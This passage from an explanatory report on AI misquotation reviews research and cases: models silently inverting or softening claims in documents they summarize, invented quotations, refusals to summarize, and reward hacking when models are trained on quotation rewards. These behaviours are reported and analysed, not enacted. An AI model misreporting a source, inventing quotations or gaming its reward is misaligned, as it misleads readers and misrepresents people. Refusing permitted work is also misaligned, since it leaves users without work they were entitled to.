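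### When editing changes the quotations

A quotation can also start out correct and go wrong later. In May 2026 the American writer Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI. Five days later a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rosenbaum eventually found 26 faulty quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that AI "fixed" some of the book's quotations while he was editing it.

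A model can put a paraphrase inside quotation marks even when no one has asked it for a quotation. Suppose a writer has quoted the mayor as saying "the drivers wasn't told about it until Friday, and I think that's on us", and asks a model to make the paragraph read better. The quotation is the roughest sentence in the paragraph, so a model that edits quoted words like any other text may change it to "the drivers weren't informed until Friday, and we take full responsibility". The mayor's name and the footnote remain, and a writer who checked the quotation before the edit has no obvious reason to check it again.

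Editors and proofreaders may not catch the change either. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing with over 4,000 tracked changes. He says people caught the obvious errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but missed some that read cleanly. An improved quotation reads more cleanly than the original, so a proofreader is less likely to stop at it.

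Editing does not easily explain all the failures, though. Rosenbaum writes that the technology journalist Kara Swisher never said a quotation attributed to her. A lightly edited quotation would still resemble something she had said. Rosenbaum also used AI to organize his research and summarize documents, and a summary could have given him quotations with no original, as Vandermeersch's did.

### When the source contradicts what the model learned

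In these cases, someone lost track of where the words came from. A model can also change the meaning of a text it has in full, because the text contradicts what it learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, by Pardis Zahraei and three colleagues at the University of Illinois, tests this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents average 264 words, and each presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim, which agrees with what models generally treat as true in one and contradicts it in the other. For example, one concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs.

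The researchers asked 22 models, including several versions saved at different stages of training, to summarize each document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, sorted the summaries into eight types. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate note of disagreement. It counted as unfaithful if it weakened the claim, called it false, appended a correction, treated the document as fiction or refused the task. The most harmful type was *silent inversion*, in which the summary reports the opposite of the claim as if the document had said it.

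For example, one document said that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o's summary said that the study had found "consistent evidence refuting the claim", although its instructions were to report only what the document stated. The summary is closer to the truth than the document, but it misreports the document.

If $F_{\text{agree}}$ is the percentage of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model's training, and $F_{\text{disagree}}$ is the percentage when it doesn't, the gap is

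$$\Delta = F_{\text{agree}} - F_{\text{disagree}}$$

A model that reported every claim equally well, regardless of its training, would have a gap of zero. When asked only for a summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On contested subjects, such as immigration policy or the nature of consciousness, the gap stayed within five points of zero. Models therefore rewrite only claims on which their training gave them a firm answer, not everything controversial.

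### How training widens the gap

The researchers could follow Tulu-3 70B through its training stages because its developers released the intermediate versions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers. DPO (direct preference optimization) then uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make the preferred kind more likely. In the last stage, the model earns rewards for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

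| Tulu-3 70B after | Faithful when the claim agrees | Faithful when it disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 points |
| DPO | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 points |
| Final stage | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 points |

DPO hardly affected the summaries of claims that agreed with the training, so it did not make the model worse at summarizing in general. The damage was greatest on the 386 pairs about health, science and social prejudice, where a false claim might do harm. For the versions in those pairs that disagreed with the training, silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9% of the summaries.

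Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. Their figures for this model do not quite support that, because hedging also rose, from 2.3% to 4.9%. Summaries that reversed the claim mostly replaced summaries that had reported it correctly.

The researchers suggest that preference data penalize a model far more for repeating a harmful claim than for summarizing a document badly. To test the role of safety training, they trained a smaller model twice, once with and once without the safety-related examples. Removing those examples reduced the gap after DPO on the potentially harmful documents from 40.4 points to 32.9, which supports the explanation, though most of the gap remained. On documents about facts and mathematics, removing them widened the gap from 20.8 points to 25.0.

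The researchers also examined a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human raters. When given pairs of answers written from templates, one faithful and one unfaithful, it scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested subjects, 78.6% on potentially harmful claims, and only 23.1% on plain factual errors, such as the sun orbiting the earth. When the researchers replaced the templates with model-written summaries, the preference for faithful answers on harmful claims disappeared. The reward model therefore favors accurate reporting in some cases, but it gives little or no incentive to report false or harmful claims accurately.

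This evidence doesn't prove that DPO itself caused the gap. Training on the same preferences with another method might have had the same effect, and in the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning had already produced nearly half of the final gap. Retraining a similar model on preferences for faithful summaries halved its gap, which suggests that the preferences matter a good deal.

### Refusals and exact extraction

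Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap in the main test, faithfully summarizing 99.0% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the disagreeing ones. But on the potentially harmful claims, it refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. A refusal is much less dangerous than an inversion because the user knows she has no summary, but she still needs one and may get it elsewhere. Edwards turned to ChatGPT after a tool intended to copy exact passages refused to do so.

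The researchers also asked for each document's main conclusion "exactly as it is stated in the document", which is the closest they came to asking for a quotation. Claude Sonnet's gap rose to 45.4 points, while most of the other models had small gaps, such as 9.0 for GPT-4o. Refusals count as unfaithful, so Claude did not necessarily misquote nearly half of the documents. The judge compared meaning rather than wording, so a model with a small gap may still have changed the wording.

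When the researchers had the models reason step by step before summarizing, Claude Sonnet reported only 10.3% of the disagreeing claims faithfully. It often dismissed the documents as fabricated or satirical. They were fabricated, since the researchers had built them from templates. An editor would want a reporter to notice that, but a summary that only calls a document fake doesn't tell readers what it claims, so they can't judge the claim for themselves.

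### From documents to speech

All of these documents imitate official announcements, and the researchers made them sound as authoritative as possible, so they differ from the way people talk. The nearest thing to speech in the study is a set of 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words. When just asked to summarize the posts, seven models misreported between 37% and 46% of them. Across all the tests on these posts, though, only two of 4,592 responses were silent inversions, and the most common error was weakening the claim. The study had no versions of the posts that agreed with the models' training, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from a conflict with that training.

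If speeches are more like the posts than the announcements, a model is more likely to soften a speaker's false claim than to reverse it. Suppose the mayor tells her council that fluoride in the tap water is poisoning children. A summary might read "The mayor raised concerns about fluoride." This leaves out the false claim, but it makes the mayor look more sensible than she was, and voters might want to know what she said.

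The labels came from a model judge, but they seem fairly reliable. When five people labelled 100 of the summaries, their majority verdict matched the judge's on 99. The sample is small and doesn't show how the judge would do on speeches. The study also did not require anything in quotation marks. A softened or reversed claim is a meaning error, and it becomes a false quotation only if a tool or a writer also presents it as the speaker's words, which can happen when a summary is turned into notes.

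### Other suspected causes

Models may have learned to misquote from imperfect examples. Maynez and colleagues tested systems trained on BBC journalists' introductions, which often add facts, so the systems could have learned to add them too. Reporters also tidy quotations, and a model that sees both the transcript and the tidied version could learn to do the same. Chen and Ou's training on exact quotations shows that examples can affect how a model quotes, but it doesn't show that bad examples cause misquotation.

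Human raters may also prefer lively text, in which case preference training would reward lively quotations. Vandermeersch blamed the models for producing "irresistible quotes" that tempt writers, according to Briefly's *Senior European journalist suspended over AI-generated quotes*. The published cases give this idea mixed support. The false Poilievre quotation included "turncoats", which is livelier than anything in his real remark, but Perplexity turned Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" into "drastic pay reductions". The false Shambaugh quotation included "personalized narratives", which is duller than the "defamatory rants" Shambaugh wrote of in a later post. Writers also choose which quotations to print, so the false ones that reach readers would tend to be livelier than the rest even if raters had no such preference.

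A preference for fluent text would fit these cases better. Zahraei and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the reward model's scores did not depend on faithfulness in real summaries. Many of those summaries were well-written corrections of the source. They did not test this explanation separately, and their summaries were not quotations.

Copyright is another possible cause. A company can be sued if its model reproduces whole articles, so it has a reason to train or instruct the model to paraphrase, and the model might then paraphrase inside quotation marks too. In Zhang and colleagues' test on clinical guidelines, most of the models copied short quotations almost perfectly when told to, which is evidence against a strong effect on quotations of that length. The effect might be stronger for longer passages, or for news articles that an assistant finds on the web. The assistants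 in the EBU study quoted such articles much less accurately, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to show that copyright limits caused the errors.

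## Training and building models to quote exactly

Developers can make a model quote more exactly by rewarding exact quotation in training, or by building software that supplies the quoted words instead of the model. Ordinary training doesn't specifically reward exact quotation, because its objective is the same for words inside and outside quotation marks.

### What ordinary training rewards

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The developer adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to maximize

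$$\sum_i \log P_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

In pretraining, a model's score rises as it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that come next, and quotation marks are scored like any other token. When a news article quotes a speech that isn't in the context, the model can't copy the words, so it can only improve its score by guessing what such a speaker would say. Most quotations in news articles probably come from sources outside the context. Pretraining therefore gives a model a lot of practice at writing plausible quotations without a source, and practice at exact copying only when the same words appear earlier in the text.

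Later training rewards whole answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factual accuracy in long answers, writes out a common version of the objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer from the model $\pi_\theta$, and $r$ is the score for that answer. The second term measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In preference training, $r$ comes from a reward model, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. A person comparing two summaries of an hour-long speech is unlikely to search the transcript for every quotation, so a fluent misquotation may score as high as an exact one.

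Developers already train models by rewarding correct answers to maths problems, which a program can check. A program can also check whether a quotation appears in a transcript, so developers could reward exact quotation in the same way.

### A reward for quotations

A reward for summaries needs at least two terms. The first can be the faithfulness score $F(D,S)$, the share of claims in the summary $S$ that the source $D$ supports. The second is the share of quotations that occur in the source. If the summary contains the quotations $q_1, \dots, q_m$, this share is

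$$Q(D,S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[q_j \text{ occurs in } D\right]$$

A summary without quotations contains no false ones, so let $Q$ be 1 in that case. The combined reward is

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,F + \lambda\, Q$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the quotations count.

Suppose the mayor tells her council, "The drivers weren't told until Friday, and I think that's on us. I will not raise property taxes this year unless the province cuts our grant." A model writes three summaries. Each correctly reports, without quotation marks, that the drivers were told only on Friday, then makes two more claims by quoting her. The table gives the rewards for $\lambda = 0.2$.

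| Summary | Its two quotations | F | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "I think that's on us" and "I will not raise property taxes this year unless the province cuts our grant" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Reworded | "I think we are to blame" and "I won't put property taxes up this year unless the province reduces our grant" | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Invented | "I think that's on us" and "Taxes are going up" | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.63 |

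GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The average here is 0.81, so training would make the exact summary more likely and the invented one less likely. It would hardly affect the reworded one, which scores only 0.01 below average.

With the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.5, the reworded summary scores 0.50 and the invented one 0.58, so the reward would favour a made-up threat over a fair rewording. This happens whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4, because the invented summary gets credit for its one exact quotation.

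*EAGER* (2026) describes a similar term in a reward for extracting events from text. The term measures how many extracted words and phrases appear verbatim in the source, and scores an output with no events as zero. A similar rule for summaries would give $Q = 0$ to a summary with no quotations, where the formula above gives 1. Under either rule, a model can earn reward without quoting well.

### How a model can game the reward

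Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even if they score well for the wrong reasons. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) measured this in models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Under plain GRPO, the reward rose to 98.9, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and matched the reference answers less well, with that score falling from 45.5 to 27.6. The share of copying nearly doubled within the first half of training. Adding a penalty for moving away from the reference model kept the answers at 60 words and the matching score at 41.8, still below its level before training.

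The reward for the mayor's summaries would have similar weaknesses. Each of these three summaries scores 1.00, the same as the exact one:

- The first paraphrases everything and quotes nothing.
- The second is also a paraphrase, but it puts quotation marks around "the drivers" and "property taxes".
- The third quotes "I think that's on us" and "I will not raise property taxes this year", and the faithfulness checker misses the missing condition.

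Scoring the quotation term as zero for the first summary, which has no quotations, as *EAGER* would, lowers its reward to 0.80. But the summary with reworded quotations also scores 0.80, so a model would gain nothing by dropping its false quotations. A false quotation must score lower than no quotation. One way is to add a point for each exact quotation, subtract a point for each false one, and divide by the number of quotations the task calls for, or by the number in the summary if that is higher. If the task calls for two, the summary without quotations still scores 0.80, but the one with reworded quotations falls to 0.60. Where a user wants no quotations, the developer can keep the penalty and drop the credit, so that the reward doesn't encourage quotations in every summary.

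A vague summary could still score well. *Only Say What You Know* describes an earlier reward for factual accuracy that also scored detail and relevance, to prevent overly short answers. A reward for summaries of the mayor's remarks would need similar checks.

To avoid rewarding trivial fragments, a developer could give credit only for quotations of at least five words. A shorter quotation would earn nothing if exact and still lose a point if false. This lowers the second summary's score to 0.80. But it gives no credit for a phrase such as "savage pay cuts", which may be the part of a speech most worth quoting. Another option is to give credit only when a quotation supports the claim next to it. "Property taxes" would fail that test, but a model or a person would have to judge whether longer quotations pass.

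The clipped promise needs a check of the surrounding passage. If a model reads the passage and finds that the quotation has changed its meaning, the quotation can count as false even though the words are exact. With all three corrections, the quotation term becomes

$$Q'(D,S) = \frac{1}{\max(m,k)}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

where $k$ is the number of quotations the task calls for. The value $v_j$ is 1 for an exact quotation of at least five words that keeps its meaning, 0 for a shorter one that does, and −1 for any quotation that is absent from the source or changes its meaning.

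| Summary | First reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No quotations | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fragments | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Clipped | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Reworded | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Invented | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Only the exact summary now gets the highest score. The clipped summary still scores as well as an honest paraphrase, because its one fair quotation cancels out the misleading one. A newsroom that considers clipping worse than dull writing could raise the penalty.

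The context check is also the easiest part to exploit, because it depends on a model's judgement. If the checker regularly misses one kind of clipping, summaries with that fault keep their full reward, and training makes them more common. People would have to read samples during training to notice the problem. The table covers only six summaries, while a real training run would produce many thousands, some with faults nobody had thought to penalize.

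Rewarding a summary as a whole may also make a false quotation more likely when the rest of the summary is good. *Copying Is Not Grounding* found that GRPO hardly distinguished between good and bad sentences. Among the sentences whose probability changed, GRPO raised the probability of 75.5% of those grounded in the documents, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. The paper proposes crediting each sentence separately. In its example of an answer with one grounded, one copied and one empty sentence, GRPO reinforced all three, while the new method reinforced the grounded sentence and discouraged the other two.

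Quotations should copy the source exactly, so a developer would have to reward copying inside quotation marks. But the same method could discourage the words of an inaccurate quotation without discouraging the rest of the summary.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model trained at DeepMind to answer questions and support each answer with an exact quotation. GopherCite looked up web pages with Google Search, wrote an answer and then quoted a passage from one of the pages, marking the start and end of the quotation in a special notation that software could read.

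The researchers first had an existing model write thousands of answers in this form and kept about 5,000 that people rated highly. After a short round of training on those examples, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Software could enforce exact copying the rest of the time, so the researchers could concentrate on the quality of the quotations. They collected 33,242 comparisons in which people chose between two answers, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. The raters also judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation was enough to show that the answer was true.

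The best version gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of one set of short factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. Letting the system decline the roughly 30% of questions it was least likely to answer well raised these figures to above 90% and 80%. An option to decline would also help a summarizer that has no source, like the tool that invented experts for Berlingske.

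However, a quotation could seem to support a false answer. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. These quotations fail in the same way as the clip of Frederick Price, because the words are exact but don't describe the real world.

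Menick and colleagues gave the reward model only the chosen quotation, not the page around it, to match what a user would see. As a result, the reward model could not detect a condition that the quotation left out. They acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out cherry-picked evidence, and suggest training a second model to look for quotations that count against the answer. For a speech, this model could search for the passage that the speaker would most want readers to see next to the quotation.

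### Quote-Tuning and newer rewards

Two years later, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to repeat passages they had memorized from Wikipedia. Their method, Quote-Tuning, needed no human ratings. A model wrote several answers to each question, and a program scored each answer by how much of it appeared in Wikipedia:

$$\mathrm{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{number of 25-character strings in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{number of 25-character strings in } x}$$

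Here $x$ is the answer and $C$ is the collection of trusted text. The program then picked pairs of answers of similar length in which one scored clearly higher, and used DPO to make answers like the higher-scoring one more likely. It matched lengths because preference training tends to make answers longer.

| Llama 2 7B on factual questions | Share matching Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Before training | 34.9% |
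| Told to use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 36.2% |
| Best of 32 answers | 50.4% |
| After Quote-Tuning | 54.5% |

The answers stayed about the same length, and their quality scores rose slightly. Training on these questions also raised the share from 26.8% to 41.4% on a different set. DPO made the Tulu models less faithful. Together with the Quote-Tuning results, this shows that DPO's effect depends on which answers the developer prefers.

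Quote-Tuning does not teach a model to use quotation marks, though, because its score rewards any matching string, whether or not the answer presents it as someone else's words. In one example, the trained model wrote that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "has won the award a record six times" without showing that it had copied the phrase. That would count as bad signposting in the EBU study. The score also doesn't show which page a string came from, or whether two neighbouring strings came from the same page. A version for summaries would have to score only the words inside quotation marks and look for matches only in the speech.

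Several newer projects reward answers that the sources support, rather than answers that copy the sources. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines rewards for matching the correct answer, citing documents that entail it, and refusing when the documents don't contain enough information. The entailment reward would discourage a model from changing the mayor's "may" to "will". But like any entailment check, it would accept the reworded tax promise inside quotation marks.

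*GenProve* (2026) comes closer to separating quotation from paraphrase. Its model links each sentence of an answer to a sentence in a document and labels the link as quotation, compression or inference. The reward depends on how well these links match those in a reference answer. A summarizer trained this way should label the reworded promise as compression, and software could then keep quotation marks off it. The label could still be wrong, so the software would also need to search the source for the exact words.

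Training on examples also works, as Chen and Ou found with their small interview model. It may matter less for the strongest current models, since most of those Zhang and colleagues tested on clinical guidelines copied accurately with prompting alone. Training is more useful for small models and for prompts that don't mention quotations.

### Letting software insert the words

A model can't misspell or reword a quotation if software inserts it. In the simplest design, software numbers the sentences of the transcript and gives the numbered text to the model. To quote a sentence, the model writes its number, and the software inserts that sentence in quotation marks. Models can learn to refer to sentences this way. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, a 2025 system whose model cites the supporting sentences in a long text by their position.

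In the mayor's case, the model would write something like "The mayor promised: [sentence 2]", and readers would see her whole promise, including the condition about the grant. The model couldn't cut the sentence short because it can only select whole sentences, which also means it can't quote a short phrase. If the developer lets it give the positions of the first and last words, it can quote "that's on us", but it can also stop before "unless" and leave out the condition.

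A model that copies quotations exactly can still misrepresent the speaker. It can pick a sentence in which the mayor was quoting her predecessor and present the words as her own, or introduce her apology with "The mayor boasted".

### Restricting what the model can write

GopherCite's researchers used another method, constrained decoding, which lets the model write the quotation but blocks any token that isn't in the source at that point. It works in four steps:

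1. The model writes the notation that opens a quotation.
2. Software finds every place in the source that matches what the model has written inside the quotation so far.
3. It sets the probability of every token that does not come next in one of those places to zero, and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. It also leaves the model the option of ending the quotation.
4. The model picks a token, and the software repeats the second and third steps until the quotation ends.

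Suppose the model is partway through the reworded tax promise and has just written "I". It gives "won't" a probability of 70%, "will" 20%, "think" 5%, and other words the rest. In the mayor's remarks, only "think" and "will" follow "I". The software therefore removes "won't" and the other words, which raises "will" to 80% and "think" to 20%, ignoring the option of stopping there. Only "not" can follow "will", so the model then either continues her sentence or stops.

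The example also shows a weakness. One time in five, the model would start copying "I think that's on us" in a sentence about taxes because its most likely word wasn't available, and the quote would be exact but irrelevant.

Menick and colleagues' results suggest this is a real problem for a model without the right training. When they gave the original Gopher model only a few examples and used constrained decoding, people found 20.7% of its answers to explanatory questions both plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% when the model answered without a quotation and a program picked the passage with the most similar wording. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including how many answers the researchers sampled, but exact copying alone clearly didn't make the quotations useful.

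The model can also end a quotation too early or put ordinary quotation marks around its own words elsewhere in the summary, and software would have to block both. In the test on clinical guidelines, Claude Haiku 4.5 often put quoted evidence directly into its sentences instead of using the citation format in its instructions. A system that controlled only that format would not have controlled those quotations.

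Constrained decoding also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so a reporter can't add it to an ordinary chatbot.

### Choosing quotations before writing

GopherCite wrote its answer first and then looked for a quotation to support it. In terms of probability, the model worked in this order:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source}) \times P(\text{quotation} \mid \text{answer}, \text{source})$$

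This order has an advantage for question answering, because the researchers could score an answer separately from its evidence. For summaries, it encourages the model to decide what the mayor said and then find words that seem to fit. The reverse order is safer:

$$P(\text{quotations} \mid \text{source}) \times P(\text{summary} \mid \text{quotations}, \text{source})$$

The model first copies out a few passages. Software checks them against the transcript, and an editor can compare them with the speech before anyone writes a story using them. The model then writes the summary and may use only those passages as quotations.

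In principle, a model that starts from the quotation is less likely to claim more than the quotation supports. On the clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5's quotations often supported only part of the claim next to them. Long claims were the hardest to support, and the two larger Claude models wrote many more sentences of over 35 words than GPT-5.4. But these Claude models also did worse than GPT-5.4 on claims of similar length, so shorter sentences would not have been enough to match it.

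A model that copies out quotations before writing the summary can still choose them unfairly. If it copies three angry passages from a mayor's mostly conciliatory speech, every quotation will be exact, but the summary will make the mayor sound furious. The model may also reword a quotation when it puts it into the summary, so the software has to search the source for the quoted words again after the summary is written.

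### Removing quotation marks from failures

The last design works with any model, including one behind a chatbot. After the model finishes, a program extracts each quotation and searches for it in the source. If it finds no match, the program removes the quotation marks and turns the sentence into a paraphrase.

For the reworded tax promise, this produces "The mayor said she won't put property taxes up this year unless the province reduces the city's grant." That is a fair paraphrase, and no reader would take the wording as hers. Besides deleting the quotation marks, the program has to change "I" to "she" and "our" to "the city's", which usually requires a model that can also make mistakes.

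Removing the quotation marks doesn't help if the content is wrong. "The mayor said taxes are going up" is as false as the quotation it came from. In the Times article, removing the marks would have left the claim that Poilievre said the turncoats should resign at once, which he had not proposed. The program should therefore remove the marks only if the source entails the content, and otherwise delete the sentence or send it to an editor. It should also tell the editor about every change, because unreported repairs would hide how often the model misquotes.

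| Design | What it prevents | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Software inserts sentences by number | Any change to the words | Choosing a misleading sentence, or introducing it unfairly |
| Constrained decoding | Any word that doesn't follow in the source | Irrelevant quotations, and stopping before a condition |
| Quotations first | Picking words to fit a claim the model has already made | An unrepresentative choice, and rewording later if nobody checks again |
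| Removing failed quotation marks | Publishing altered words as a quotation | False paraphrases, and exact quotations out of context |

All four designs depend on the source being accurate. If the transcript is missing a "not", the first two will copy that error into the quotation.

### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant should not mislead users by deliberately saying something untrue or withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, says that its model Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone. This includes deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing.

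Both rules forbid inventing words in a quotation. They also forbid deliberately leaving the condition off the mayor's tax promise, even though the remaining words are exact.

But both rules are about deliberate deception, and most of the misquotations in the published cases look like accidents. A model that smooths a quotation while editing a paragraph may not be trying to mislead anyone. Developers could cover that case by adding a rule about the result, such as "Put words in quotation marks only if you can find them in the source." A program could check whether a model followed this rule, which is much easier than judging whether it meant to deceive.

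### Checking a summary against memory

A study of memory suggests that reading a summary of a speech can change what reporters who attended it remember, so they may need the recording to check the summary even if they feel able to do without it. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) first asked ChatGPT and Gemini for factual summaries of two short animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision.

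The researchers then showed people one of the videos, which differed mainly in whether the car approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, the participants read a summary and answered 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign. The researchers, not the models, had introduced these errors by editing the AI-written summaries, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out.

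Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is worse than guessing. Nearly all participants (96.6%) correctly remembered whether the video took place by day or at night, so the misled group had not forgotten the whole video. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

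In 1978 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues found the same effect when they gave people false information about a road sign they had seen in a series of slides. According to SmarterArticles, the effect was stronger when people received the false information just before the test. A reporter who checks a summary against her memory right after reading it is in much the same position.

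The study tested one visual detail, not spoken words, and participants were answering questions about the video rather than checking the summary for errors. A reporter looking for errors might do better, though another experiment suggests that this would help only partly. Emily Spearing and four colleagues studied false details in AI-written police reports. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), they had 432 people read an accurate account of an incident and, a day later, a report on it. According to their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), errors in such reports can distort memory, and two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave partial protection.

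Memory is probably an even weaker check for quotations. People tend to remember what a speaker meant better than the exact words, so a fair paraphrase in quotation marks will sound right to someone who was there. A reporter can reduce the risk by writing down what she remembers before she reads the summary, but she still needs the recording to confirm the words. The mayor's approval doesn't replace the recording either, because the mayor would also be relying on memory after reading the summary.

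## Who answers for a model's misquotation

A person misquoted by a language model could blame the model's developer, the organization that used it, or the person who passed the quotation on. In the United States, a libel plaintiff must prove that the defendant communicated a false statement about the plaintiff to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. No American court appears to have decided a libel claim over a quotation made up by a model. The existing cases concern false accusations, but a false quotation would raise most of the same questions.

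| Case | What the AI allegedly wrote | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. | OpenAI won in May 2025. |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | He took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. | The two sides settled in August 2025. |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales. | In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had moved the case out of state court too late. |
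| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | He had committed sexual assault and other crimes. | A judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | He was serving a life sentence for murder. | Part of the claim survived in September 2026, and he amended it in October. |

The law firm Haynes Boone describes the Meta and Wolf River suits in its survey of such cases. Reason (2026) reported the January ruling, and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) covers the Illinois case.

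Walters is the only case in which a judge has ruled on the evidence. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more requests, it wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. The model had invented a summary of a document it didn't have, as Berlingske's tool did three years later. Within about an hour and a half, Riehl found out that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

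### Publication

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot may show a statement to only one person. A politician who asks a chatbot about herself and gets a made-up quotation has no libel claim unless someone else sees it too. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google for defamation, the company told a Delaware court that he had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone they misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, Reuters).

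Starbuck said that his children, his colleagues and two people who had approached him knew of the accusations. He also relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he accused of constant falsehood. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the judge allowed the figure because, at that stage, a Delaware court only considers whether a claim could possibly succeed. The figure is very weak evidence, since chatbots don't normally have access to records of what other users saw. Adams acknowledged that Starbuck may have trouble proving who received the statements.

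A misquotation in an automatic meeting summary would be easier to prove, because the email system records who received it.

### Falsity and disclaimers

A court would apply the material-change test from Masson to a false quotation. The plaintiff must also show that a reasonable reader would take the quotation as a statement of fact, and AI companies argue that their warnings prevent readers from doing so.

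The warnings helped OpenAI in a Georgia defamation lawsuit. According to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated disclaimers, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff. According to an analysis for the think tank AEI, this outcome has the benefit of giving companies a reason to be open about their products' faults.

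Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", as quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. His objection is a good one, because a warning attached to every answer doesn't tell the reader which sentence is wrong. Goldman points out that if such warnings were always enough, nobody could win a case like this. Tedone (2026), a lawyer writing about how English courts might see the case, expects warnings to become a weaker defence as people come to trust AI and stop checking it.

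Other judges have not yet accepted the defence. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Bot Mutiny reports that the Illinois court found the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

A disclaimer should excuse a misquotation less than it excuses an error in an ordinary sentence. "AI may make mistakes" is a general warning, while quotation marks mean that these exact words are the speaker's. A company could warn instead that its quotations may be paraphrases, which would be more honest but would also show that it knew about the problem. A reader might then reasonably wonder why it hadn't removed the quotation marks.

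### Reference to the plaintiff

An attributed quotation usually identifies the speaker, but models can confuse people with similar names. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its search engine Bing combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted in a terrorism case. The court sent his claim to arbitration.

A false quotation can also defame two people. If a summary quotes the mayor as saying that her transport chief takes bribes, it may defame the chief by accusing him and the mayor by making her look like someone who makes such accusations carelessly.

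### Whose knowledge counts

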